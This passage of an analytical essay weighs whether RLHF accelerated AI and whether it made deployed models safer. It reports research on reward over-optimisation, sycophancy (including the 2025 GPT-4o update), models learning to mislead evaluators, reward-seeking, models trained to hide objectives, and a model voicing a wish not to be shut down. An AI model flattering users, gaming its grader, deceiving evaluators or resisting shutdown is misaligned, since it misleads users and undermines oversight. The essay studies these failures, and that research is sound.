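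Christiano had objected that many other things also influenced investment, including the invention of transformers, decisions by Google's leaders and the existence of OpenAI. If each received as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, he argued, the total would far exceed the variation that needed explaining. But a third commenter pointed out that separate causes do not add up in this way. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each shift it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². Credit can also total more than 100 percent when causes depend on each other. For example, if a company needed both of its founders to exist, each can be credited with the whole company.

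Another reader thought the totals were too high. If four technology companies each invested $50 billion, with two dollars going to equipment for every dollar of salary, each would need about 55,000 people working on AI at $300,000 a year, or at least a quarter of its staff. The reader guessed that the large companies would invest about $50 billion between them. But a smaller total doesn't help Christiano's argument, because $10 billion would be a larger share of it.

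Once Christiano understood how broadly Habryka was counting, he said he would probably agree that ChatGPT had raised investment by $10 billion, or 2 to 5 percent. He still attributed the harm to OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT rather than to RLHF, and he accepted that people could reasonably call that decision "really destructive".

### How much time the money cost

If AI progress rose in proportion to investment, spending 2 to 5 percent more for a year would produce between 1 and 2.6 extra weeks of progress. Christiano guessed less than a week, citing diminishing returns and the importance of skilled people, whose numbers take time to grow. If the increase in investment lasted, he thought it might bring artificial general intelligence one to two weeks closer. Overall, he estimated a delay of one to four weeks if OpenAI had simply not released ChatGPT.

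Habryka estimated a speedup of 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money that followed ChatGPT was three to five times as harmful as other AI investment, because more of it was aimed directly at general intelligence. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had transformed the race between companies. The three-to-five multiplier explains most of the difference between his estimate and Christiano's, because it would raise Christiano's range from 1 to 4 weeks to 3 to 20 weeks.

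Both estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. RLHF's part is each estimate multiplied by the share of ChatGPT's effect that depended on RLHF. The table uses the middle of each range, 2.5 and 12 weeks, with Habryka's share of 50 percent and an illustrative share of 10 percent for someone who thinks supervised fine-tuning would have done nearly as well.

| Time that ChatGPT cost | If RLHF accounts for 10 percent | If RLHF accounts for 50 percent |
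|---|---|---|
| 2.5 weeks | 1.8 days | 8.8 days |
| 12 weeks | 8.4 days | 42 days |

The two assumptions matter about equally within this table, but the share could also be close to zero. If a chatbot without RLHF would have had the same reception, RLHF did not speed up AI through ChatGPT, however large ChatGPT's effect was. The quality of the alternatives to RLHF therefore makes the most difference to the answer, and it is also the part that experiments can provide some evidence about.

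Christiano's "few days" refers to something else. In a footnote that he added long after publishing the post, he guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period. Four years is 1,461 days, so with a speed-up of 0.3 percent the gain is:

1,461 × 0.003 ≈ 4.4 days

A speed-up of 0.1 percent would amount to 1.5 days, and 1 percent would amount to nearly 15. The result depends on the percentage, which Christiano called a wild guess. For his work to have sped up AI by eight weeks, the low end of Habryka's range for ChatGPT, the speed-up would have to be 56 days out of 1,461, or 3.8 percent.

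He also guessed that he was among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top 10. If 100 people each added 0.3 percent, they would account for 30 percent of progress. At 3.8 percent each, the total would be 380 percent, which is possible only if their contributions depended heavily on one another. A few tenths of a percent is therefore believable for one person, but RLHF was the work of many people, so one person's share does not show how much it sped up AI. The calculation covers only the years up to 2020, and if RLHF sped up AI mainly through ChatGPT, most of its effect came later.

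Christiano thought that losing even a week would not have done major harm. Few people were working to reduce the risk from AI in 2018, so little safety work would have been lost. This assumes that the later, busier stages last as long as they otherwise would have. If early investment also speeds up those stages, the lost time includes weeks when many more people are working on safety.

A commenter on Ngo's essay gave another reason to value the early years. The commenter argued that companies and governments will pay attention once AI systems start to fail in obvious ways, and that researchers will then have about the same amount of time to respond whether the failures start early or late. Making them start sooner only removes years in which people could have worked on less obvious problems.

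Habryka was more worried about the number of competitors than about the weeks of speedup. He considered Microsoft and Google less careful than the existing AI labs, and expected regulation to be harder once both were committed to AI. Another commenter thought it might become easier, because large companies sometimes welcome rules that burden smaller rivals, and a public alarmed by sudden progress might support regulation.

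### Whether someone else would have done it

Christiano had always expected somebody to develop RLHF. He thought the early work was still valuable, partly because it offered a cleaner method than the improvised ones companies might otherwise use. He also thought that without RLHF, those improvised methods would most likely have worked just as well.

His main example was Schulman, who led the work on ChatGPT. Christiano thought that a reinforcement learning specialist drawn to language models by GPT-3's success would have done the same thing, or something equally good, without the safety team's work. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have stayed away if people had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercialisation. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

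Schulman says the safety team's work on summaries drew him to RLHF, which supports Habryka on the timing. But Schulman also had a reasonable substitute, since WebGPT got its best results without reinforcement learning.

Habryka's strongest evidence was that no laboratory focused on capabilities had set up RLHF before ChatGPT, apart from Anthropic, which he did not count because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. He put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was almost two and a half years, so competitors had even more time to set it up than he thought. He did not mention Sparrow, which DeepMind presented in September 2022, but Irving, who led that work, had also come from OpenAI.

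These systems make ChatGPT look easier to replace than RLHF. Anthropic reportedly had a usable chatbot before ChatGPT came out and held it back to avoid speeding up the race. If OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, a similar product could have appeared within months, but its developers would have learned RLHF from the same small group of people. The evidence that outsiders would have developed the method themselves is independent work on news summaries in 2019, which used a much smaller model. That work makes a delay of a few years more plausible than RLHF never being developed, but a delay that long would still be significant in the argument over whether RLHF sped up AI.

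One commenter on *What just happened?* accused defenders of the work of "a kind of accounting fraud", taking credit for its good effects while assuming the bad ones would have happened anyway. Christiano's position avoids this if he counts the same head start when weighing both the benefits and the harms. He can then argue that three years of early research helped safety more than a few days of acceleration hurt it.

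However, he told Habryka that the best argument against the value of the early work was that most of the follow-up research did not work well with GPT-3 and started to work only with later models. He had expected methods such as debate to give interesting results with a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. On this argument, researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on ideas that worked with smaller models.

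Some defenders of the safety-minded labs imagine a world in which nobody had founded one. In their scenario, investment in AI starts later, and language models spread through offices as tools for customer service and purchasing. Companies see no reason to pay for human preference data, so they block forbidden words instead. They eventually develop RLHF to reduce complaints. By the time they discover how well scaling works, chips are cheaper and more plentiful, so progress is faster, and hardly anyone is thinking about safety.

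The story is coherent, and its author rightly treats concern about safety as something that might not have existed. But the author also chose how quickly chips would improve and how late companies would notice scaling, and those choices produce the ending. The author also removed OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. A world with these companies but without RLHF would have been much more like the real one, so the story is weak evidence about RLHF in particular.

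### The overhang argument

Christiano argued that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang, which is unused potential for fast progress that builds up while a technology is held back. In his view, people would have underestimated language models for longer and invested less in them. When they noticed their mistake, they would have invested heavily, and AI would have improved more abruptly. He thought this would have cancelled most of the benefit of going slower.

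Christiano illustrated this with the cost of training the first AI system powerful enough to transform society, and said he would much rather it cost $10 billion than $1 billion. If the most anyone could spend on training is $100 billion, a company with a $1 billion system can scale it up a hundredfold as fast as it can buy the chips, but a company with a $10 billion system can scale it up only tenfold. He wanted this scaling to be slow because he expected most useful safety work to happen when researchers could study systems close to the dangerous ones.

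The example works only if the limit stays fixed. If early success persuades investors to raise it to $1 trillion, the $10 billion system can also grow a hundredfold, and the ending is no longer slower. Ngo thinks something like this has happened. He notes that AI investment accounted for 39 percent of real economic growth in the United States in the first nine months of 2025.

Ngo also objects to how people used the argument. He says safety researchers defended speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that some other bottleneck would limit AI later. If they speed up every input, no bottleneck is left. He recalls Sam Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would reduce an overhang of computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the supposedly dangerous supply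 of computing power.

His last objection is that AI systems may be able to improve AI software quickly by themselves, without more chips. If so, a chip shortage will not slow the final stage, and work that brought the software closer was harmful. Several prominent safety researchers now take this possibility seriously, and Ngo says Christiano is one of them.

A commenter defended the argument by restating it, saying everyone had always agreed that working on capabilities now brings powerful AI closer. The commenter's claim was that if AI reaches a given level sooner, it will improve more slowly from there, because fewer chips will exist. This would hold even if most of the improvement came from software, since AIs doing research need computers to run on. The commenter conceded that the argument fails if impressive demonstrations cause people to build more chips. Another defender answered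 that chip production would have surged whenever the race began, and would have surged faster if the race had begun later.

The restated argument is sound, but it cannot show that RLHF was justified without numbers that nobody has. The benefit depends on how many more chips the world would have had after a delay, and the harm depends on how many chips companies built because of the early excitement. Events since 2023 have made the harm look larger. One commenter who had found the argument extremely convincing later doubted that a four-year delay to language models would have made subsequent progress much faster. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team and defends much of Christiano's other reasoning, said that in retrospect the overhang arguments were bad or half-baked.

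### Ngo's case against the safety researchers

In *What just happened?*, Ngo makes a different accusation from Habryka's. He objects to how safety researchers made their decisions. He is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, because he does not think anyone can reliably calculate such large effects. He argues that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals, which he calls "pessimization", should not be trusted with great power.

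His best evidence is that in 2022, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic each had a system resembling ChatGPT, and people who said they were motivated by alignment played a leading part in building all three. Each group could justify the work by saying that someone else would do it, but that someone else was mostly another group of safety researchers with the same excuse. Ngo suggests that the prediction might have been false if all of them had refused.

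This is a serious problem for the claim that RLHF was inevitable. A person in one of these groups could truthfully say that leaving would change little, even if the groups together could have changed a great deal. So estimates like Christiano's "few days" can be reasonable for each individual without showing that the community had a small effect. How long a joint refusal would have delayed things is still unknown, because it depends on what Google, Meta and others would have done next.

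Ngo adds that a far-sighted person interested only in capabilities would have changed very little in the papers on RLHF. Christiano's theoretical work had assumed that systems which imitate people are safe, whereas the papers used RLHF because it performed better than imitation. This is a fair description of the engineering, but it doesn't show that the motive was false, since Christiano had argued since 2015 that training on human judgements was the place to start.

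Ngo's use of InstructGPT is the weakest part of his case. Christiano claims that supervised learning would have made ChatGPT about as successful. Ngo responds by citing a small InstructGPT model that beat a GPT-3 model over 100 times its size. He misreads this result, because that GPT-3 model had not received supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI's comparison of RLHF with supervised fine-tuning at the same model size is still evidence against Christiano, but the effect is much smaller than the one Ngo describes.

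Beth Barnes, a former colleague of Christiano's, also doubted the hundredfold figure, because InstructGPT had probably learned the tastes of the people who judged it. Ngo accepted in the comments that this could reduce the figure a great deal. However, OpenAI's check with contractors who had produced none of the training data counts against her explanation. Ngo then fell back on the narrower point that Christiano had co-written a paper reporting large effects from RLHF shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and did not mention it when he played down those effects in 2023.

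Marks wrote the most detailed reply from inside an AI company. He said he would probably have made the same choices as Christiano, so he should change course if those choices had made things worse. But he did not think Ngo had shown this, because Ngo had listed the ways safety research helped AI companies without carefully weighing the benefits. Marks thought some commercial effect was unavoidable, since many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment failures. He also defended starting with RLHF, because if researchers had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, they could not have known whether the improvement came from the debate or just from the human judgements.

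Ngo replied that the weighing Marks wanted would require counterfactuals that nobody can evaluate reliably. He proposed that the community treat arguments based on such counterfactuals as rationalisation unless the person making them has shown a lot of integrity, for example by publicly criticising an employer. Another commenter objected that this would rule out too many reasonable plans, and preferred that people do their honest best with difficult questions. Ngo's rule would also make it hard to defend beneficial work, since almost any claim to have changed the future depends on a counterfactual.

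In the discussion, a commenter showed Ngo that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, had praised the 2020 paper on summaries when it came out. Yudkowsky explained that he was pleased to see researchers measure how far they could push a reward model before quality fell. Ngo said this moved him a little towards thinking the work had been a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

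An OpenAI researcher who had worked on reinforcement learning at the time thought the essay described many of the dynamics correctly, but not the researcher's own reasoning. The researcher remembered telling everyone involved in WebGPT that looking things up was obviously not a good way to make AI safer, so at least one person at OpenAI doubted the safety case before ChatGPT launched.

Ngo also criticised Christiano for not speaking out against OpenAI while he worked there. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appointed Christiano to its board and its safety and security committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described his earlier work on RLHF as foundational. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 percent within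 a year and 15 percent within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

Commenters asked whether he had signed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left in 2021. He confirmed that he had signed the company's standard agreement and had not said so publicly before, so readers of his 2023 defence did not know. This is a reason for some caution about what he leaves unsaid about the company, but it has little bearing on his estimates, which others can check against the evidence.

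### The stronger charge, about language models

In his exchange with Habryka, Christiano said the big argument for a negative impact was about safety-minded people helping to train language models, not about RLHF. Habryka's own estimates are consistent with this, since he guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had increased total investment more than the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT had.

Amodei's part in building GPT-2 and GPT-3 is the main example. Christiano has since told Ngo that he did not support scaling up GPT-2, so Ngo's account of Christiano's opposition does not rest only on what colleagues said. However, Christiano's estimate of a few days includes his own part in training early language models.

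Irving's move to DeepMind is another example. According to Ngo, the few people there who thought seriously about general intelligence mostly expected it to need some kind of body, and trained agents in simulated worlds. The company paid little attention to GPT-1 or GPT-2. In a passage Ngo quotes from *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby writes that Irving's arrival "tipped the balance". Irving argued that text already contains much of what people have learned from living in the world, so a model could learn it without a body. In 2020, he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model.

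Some safety researchers defended this work by arguing that language models were a safer route to general intelligence than agents trained by reinforcement learning. Ngo doubts that they meant it, because all three companies built large language models and then applied reinforcement learning to them. That inference is weak, because RLHF with a KL penalty keeps a model close to one that learned from human text, which is very different from training an agent from scratch in a simulated world. Like those researchers, Marks thinks language models turned out to be the safer kind of AI.

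Even if language models were a safer route to advanced AI, they may also have been a faster one. Ngo now believes they were what AI most needed to advance. If so, the people who persuaded DeepMind to build them may have sped up AI more than those who invented a way to fine-tune them. Google had invented the transformer and would probably have scaled it up eventually. But GPT-3 came out more than two years before ChatGPT, and in that time Google did not release a comparable chatbot to the public.

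## Whether RLHF made deployed models safer, 2022 to 2026

The researchers who built RLHF hoped it would fix ordinary misbehaviour, such as ignoring instructions or abusing users. They also hoped it would expose harder problems while AI systems were still weak enough to study safely, especially the problem of supervising work that people cannot judge well. Few of them thought human ratings alone would keep a very capable system under control.

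The first hope largely came true. InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3, and later assistants refused many dangerous requests. But in 2023 Casper and colleagues listed serious faults that remained in models trained with RLHF. The models leaked private information, invented facts and sometimes expressed a wish not to be shut down. Users could get round the refusals with specially worded prompts, known as jailbreaks. Some studies found that ChatGPT's models had become more politically biased after RLHF, for reasons nobody had established. Most of the other faults also occur in models without RLHF, so the list is much stronger evidence that RLHF failed to fix faults than that it made models worse.

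### Measuring over-optimisation

Over-optimisation was the first of the harder problems that anyone measured in detail. Stiennon and colleagues had seen people's opinion of summaries rise and then fall as training pushed the reward model's score up, but every point on their curve needed human judges. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a model, which made many more measurements affordable:

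1. **Choose a stand-in for people.** They took InstructGPT's reward model, which has 6 billion parameters, and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. They called it the gold model.
2. **Train imperfect copies.** The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of these comparisons. They are called proxies.
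3. **Optimise against a proxy.** The researchers either trained a policy by reinforcement learning or used best-of-*n*, in which the policy writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one.
4. **Score the results twice.** The proxy's score is what a developer would see, and the gold score is what the developer wants.

The proxy's score went on rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved by *d*, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

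- Best-of-*n*: gold score = d(a − b × d)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b × ln d)

The number *a* sets how quickly quality rises at first, and *b* sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.2, the gold score under best-of-*n* peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. With more answers, the chosen one gets worse on average, and at a distance of 5 the improvement is gone. The decline is gentler with reinforcement learning, where the gold score returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak, compared with twice the distance for best-of-*n*.

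The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

For quality to fall, the proxy has to be wrong about answers unlike those it was trained on. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, so the proxy gives them higher scores even where the extra words make an answer worse. Random error alone would not make quality fall. If the proxy's score were true quality plus equally variable noise, half of every increase in the score would still be real, and quality would keep rising.

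Larger proxies had a smaller *b*, so policies could optimise against them for longer. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, so the more capable policy was no better at exploiting the proxy. This is mildly reassuring, but Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes.

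Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty made training settle closer to the starting model, but at any given distance the gold score was no higher than without the penalty. Stopping training early would have had the same effect. They warned that this result might depend on their settings.

Their formula also gives a reason to keep collecting feedback. Suppose developers retrain the reward model *k* times, and the policy covers an equal share of the distance in each round. If *a* and *b* stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is:

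k × (d/k) × (a − b × ln(d/k)) = d(a − b × ln d + b × ln k)

The last term is the gain from retraining, which is about 1.39 × b × d after four rounds. This fits the 2017 experiments and Anthropic's experience, where fresh comparisons improved the results, but Gao and colleagues did not test the calculation.

### How much more feedback helps

Some developers now train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, but this does not avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. Correcting for the length of answers did not remove the decline in quality, and may have made it worse.

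Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible improvement depends on the amount of feedback. In a simplified model of the problem, they proved that the average gain in true quality cannot exceed:

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ measures how much answers vary in quality, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If *p* is 1, then 1,000 comparisons limit the gain to about 3.9σ, and a million limit it to about 5.4σ. A thousand times as much feedback therefore raises the ceiling by only 38 percent. With 1,000 comparisons, moving the policy beyond a divergence of about 7.6 cannot raise the ceiling and risks over-optimisation.

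The researchers tested the general pattern with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the pattern explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in their results. Developers can delay over-optimisation by buying more feedback, but the cost rises steeply.

All three studies used a "gold" model to supply the true score. They measure how a reward model fails to copy the gold model, but leave out cases where the gold model is wrong. A gold model trained on the same videos would have scored the simulated robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object as a success.

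### Agreement as a way to win approval

A perfect copy of people's judgements would still contain their weaknesses, one of which is a liking for agreement. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it seeks approval in unwanted ways, for instance by endorsing a user's mistake. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on four tasks:

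- **Feedback.** The assistants praised an argument, poem or mathematical solution more if the user claimed to like it, and less if the user claimed to dislike it.
- **Challenges.** When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often abandoned correct answers. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions.
- **Suggested answers.** A user's tentative wrong guess reduced accuracy by up to 27 percent, with Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least.
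- **Repeated mistakes.** Asked to analyse a poem that the user had credited to the wrong poet, the assistants often went along with the error, although they could name the real author when asked.

To find out whether human feedback was responsible, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 label them for 23 features. They used these labels to fit a statistical model that predicted which reply people preferred. People favoured truthful replies, but they also favoured replies that matched the user's views, which was consistently among the most predictive features. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

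The reward model behind Claude 2 similarly rewarded both accuracy and agreement with the user. Sharma and colleagues used it to score replies to 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still won 45 percent of the time. The test was severe because each sycophantic reply was the best of 4,096 attempts. Human judges, who could not look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

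Two kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but using the reward model to choose the best of several replies reduced two kinds. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explained how RLHF can either increase or reduce sycophancy. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief in 20 percent of its replies and corrects it in the rest, so the odds of agreement are 1 to 4. If the reward model scores every agreeing reply one point higher and the KL penalty's coefficient is 1, ideal training multiplies those odds by *e*, or about 2.72. The model then agrees about 40 percent of the time. If agreeing replies score one point lower instead, it agrees about 8 percent of the time.

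The researchers then measured how often real reward models favor agreeing with a user's mistake. For each question containing a mistake, they generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections and compared the average scores. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30 to 40 percent of questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of many replies made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

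Shapira and colleagues proposed deducting points for agreeing with a false belief. In the example, deducting one point would bring agreement back to 20 percent. But developers would need a reliable way to detect such agreement, and a policy could also learn to exploit the detector's errors.

Human feedback is not the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from base models to finished assistants. When a question included a claim about the answer, even the base models shifted their answers towards it, and they shifted more for a professor's claim than for an unreliable stranger's.

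Models' tendency to give in when a user objects came mostly from training after the base model. The three base models that could be tested in conversation usually kept a correct answer when a user objected without giving a reason. Most of the finished assistants dropped more than half of the answers they had held loosely, and between 6 and 52 percent of those they had held most firmly. The behaviour had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, and further training on preferences reduced it in the Tülu 3 models and increased it in the OLMo 2 models. Because that preference training used comparisons directly, without a reward model, the result is little evidence about RLHF in the narrow sense, though it is evidence against blaming RLHF for every assistant that gives in.

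Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, add that researchers in this field have not checked whether people perceive the models' replies as sycophantic. This omission matters more for praise and tone than for factual questions, where users' perceptions don't affect whether an answer is correct.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

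One of the changes was an extra reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI said the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). It said the update also included newer data and changes to memory (quoted in Willison, 2025). Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but together they may have caused the problem.

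Shapira and colleagues suspect that reward models are more biased towards agreement when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the replies, because that person may share a mistake in the prompt. ChatGPT's feedback buttons collect this kind of judgement. The update is consistent with their conjecture but cannot confirm it, because OpenAI changed several things at once.

According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI also had some warning from testers who thought the model seemed slightly off, but it launched the model after users responded well in A/B tests, which compare different users' reactions to different versions. Those tests could not independently check a reward based on users' approval. If users like flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the tests.

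The episode also shows how much the kind of feedback matters. Users' quick reactions encouraged the sycophancy that OpenAI's existing reward had been restraining. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI could fix the problem quickly because users recognised it.

### More convincing without being more correct

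Users are less likely to notice a mistake that looks like a good answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training could teach a model to make such mistakes without anyone intending it. They used two tasks with known answers so they could compare the answers people approved of with the correct ones.

In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it against two reward models, one learned from people's judgements of such arguments and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In the second task, another model of the same size wrote computer programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which imitated how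 people check programs in a hurry. Because this check was automatic, the programming experiment is not RLHF in the narrow sense.

The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The table shows the results after training. A false positive is a wrong output that the evaluator accepted as correct.

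| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before training. When answering questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and kept its arguments consistent, while the earlier model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. On programming tasks, the trained model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model improved and misled people far less often.

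Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since reviewed the code behind these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they describe major bugs that they think made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs for one experiment, they could not reproduce the effect. A commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* reports that Wen defended the setup as realistic, but the commenter disagrees.

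Wrong outputs did mislead the people in the original study. But it is now uncertain how often competent RLHF produces a model that misleads people in this way, so the percentages in the table are a poor guide to commercial systems. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

### Which limits can be fixed

Casper and colleagues divided the problems with RLHF into tractable ones, which better methods could address within RLHF, and fundamental ones, which could be fully solved only by a method other than RLHF. Developers who use RLHF need other safeguards against the fundamental problems.

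They classed most of the problems with collecting feedback as tractable:

- Developers can choose a more representative group of evaluators.
- They can give evaluators more time and pay them in ways that do not reward haste.
- They can look out for an evaluator who deliberately supplies bad data, for example by approving harmful replies whenever a certain phrase appears.
- They can show evaluators more of what happened, which would have exposed the robot hand's false grasp.

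The first fundamental problem is that evaluators can get the answer wrong even when they have everything they need. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with unlimited time to check model-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors. They expect this to get worse with systems that outperform people, because nobody will know which way the judgements are wrong. People can also be misled, so RLHF can reward a model for misleading them. Budgets are limited too, so developers must trade the quality of feedback against its quantity. For example, judging long conversations is expensive, so RLHF will tend to work less well on them.

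Casper and colleagues say that the line between tractable and fundamental problems is not sharp, and sycophancy fits both categories. They treat evaluators' biases as tractable, but they also mention sycophancy when discussing how policies exploit people. The sycophancy in the GPT-4o update was tractable because OpenAI could see the fault and change the rewards. A false claim that experts also believe is harder to correct, because collecting more of the same judgements would reinforce it.

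### Learning to please the grader

Daniel Dewey's objection to reinforcement learning assumed that a trained system would make plans to obtain its reward. A language model that did this would help its users only to the extent that its grader rewarded it for helping.

Researchers could test whether training makes a model seek reward by teaching it that its grader rewards one behavior and its users want another, then seeing which it chooses. If versions from later in training chose the rewarded behavior more often, that would suggest that training was having this effect.

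Training on varied tasks might encourage reward-seeking, because working out what the grader rewards can help with every kind of task, unlike a trick that works on only one.

This argument applies to reinforcement learning in general, whether the grader is a reward model fitted to human judgements, another AI model or an automatic test. It is therefore no reason to think that human feedback is worse than other rewards. But RLHF for a chatbot uses one reward model for a great variety of requests, which is some reason to look for reward-seeking there too.

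### Whether RLHF hides problems

Some critics think RLHF made the situation worse by hiding misalignment. People give low ratings to behaviour that alarms them, so training removes that behaviour first. Faults that people cannot see are not penalised and may remain. Developers then have a polite product, fewer warning signs and a reason to build something more powerful. A capable enough system might behave well during training because it expects people to correct it otherwise.

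Defenders reply that RLHF made these problems easier to produce and study. Gao and colleagues needed a working reward model before they could measure what happens when a policy exploits one. Sharma and colleagues could trace sycophancy to its sources because they had Anthropic's human preference comparisons and the reward model used to train Claude 2. Human feedback also provides the baseline Sam Marks wanted for judging methods such as debate.

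Researchers can also use what they know about reward models to build a faulty system on purpose. Anthropic trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and hide that it was doing so, then had four teams investigate it. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a version that anyone can use to test methods of finding hidden objectives.

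However, faults planted deliberately may differ from those that arise by accident. Wen and colleagues tested a method that had scored 99.3 at detecting bad code from a deliberately sabotaged model, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On the model they had trained themselves, it did no better than chance. The doubts about their training also apply to this result, but it is a reason not to rely on detectors that have worked only on planted faults.

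The reply is convincing for over-optimisation and factual sycophancy, because researchers can use questions with known answers to test whether approved answers are true. It is weaker for work that nobody can check. It also depends on developers acting on what researchers find. Sharma and colleagues published their results a year and a half before the GPT-4o update, yet OpenAI launched it without a specific test for sycophancy that could block the release.

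### Good behaviour beyond the training examples

Since 2022, some safety researchers have become more optimistic about methods like RLHF. They had feared that a model would learn to behave well only in situations resembling its training, while its abilities carried over everywhere. Their main counterexample is Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in 2024. It acts as if it cares about people in a surprisingly wide range of circumstances, including some that its developers did not plan for. The optimists add that when models exploit their rewards, they mostly exaggerate human habits, such as agreeing too readily or overusing bulleted lists, rather than behaving in the stranger ways the optimists had expected.

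Critics answer that they had expected RLHF to appear to work for years, then fail when systems could outwit their evaluators or act over long periods without supervision. Good behaviour before that point hardly tests their prediction. They also object that optimists keep citing a model from 2024. Newer models are better at recognising when they are being tested, so their good behaviour is harder to interpret.

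Some critics cite Bing's Sydney and the GPT-4o update as proof that training still goes wrong in bizarre ways. The GPT-4o update is a fair example, but Sydney is doubtful because Microsoft may not have used RLHF to train it.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. One of the optimists agreed that the central problems remain unsolved and valued the evidence at about one bit, which doubles the odds of success and would raise an estimate of one in two to two in three. It is also unclear how much human feedback contributed. Anthropic was already using AI judgements for harmlessness when it trained Claude 2, and those judgements may have contributed as much as human ones to the good character that people admire in its later models.

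## What safety researchers built on RLHF, and what replaced it, 2018 to 2026

Christiano, Irving and Leike wanted RLHF to lead to methods for supervising work that people cannot judge unaided. In 2018 they and their colleagues published three plans for doing this, each using AI to help people judge the work. Companies had commercial reasons to make chatbots helpful and polite, but less reason to work on this harder problem, so an early start on RLHF should have helped safety most on this problem.

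### Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling

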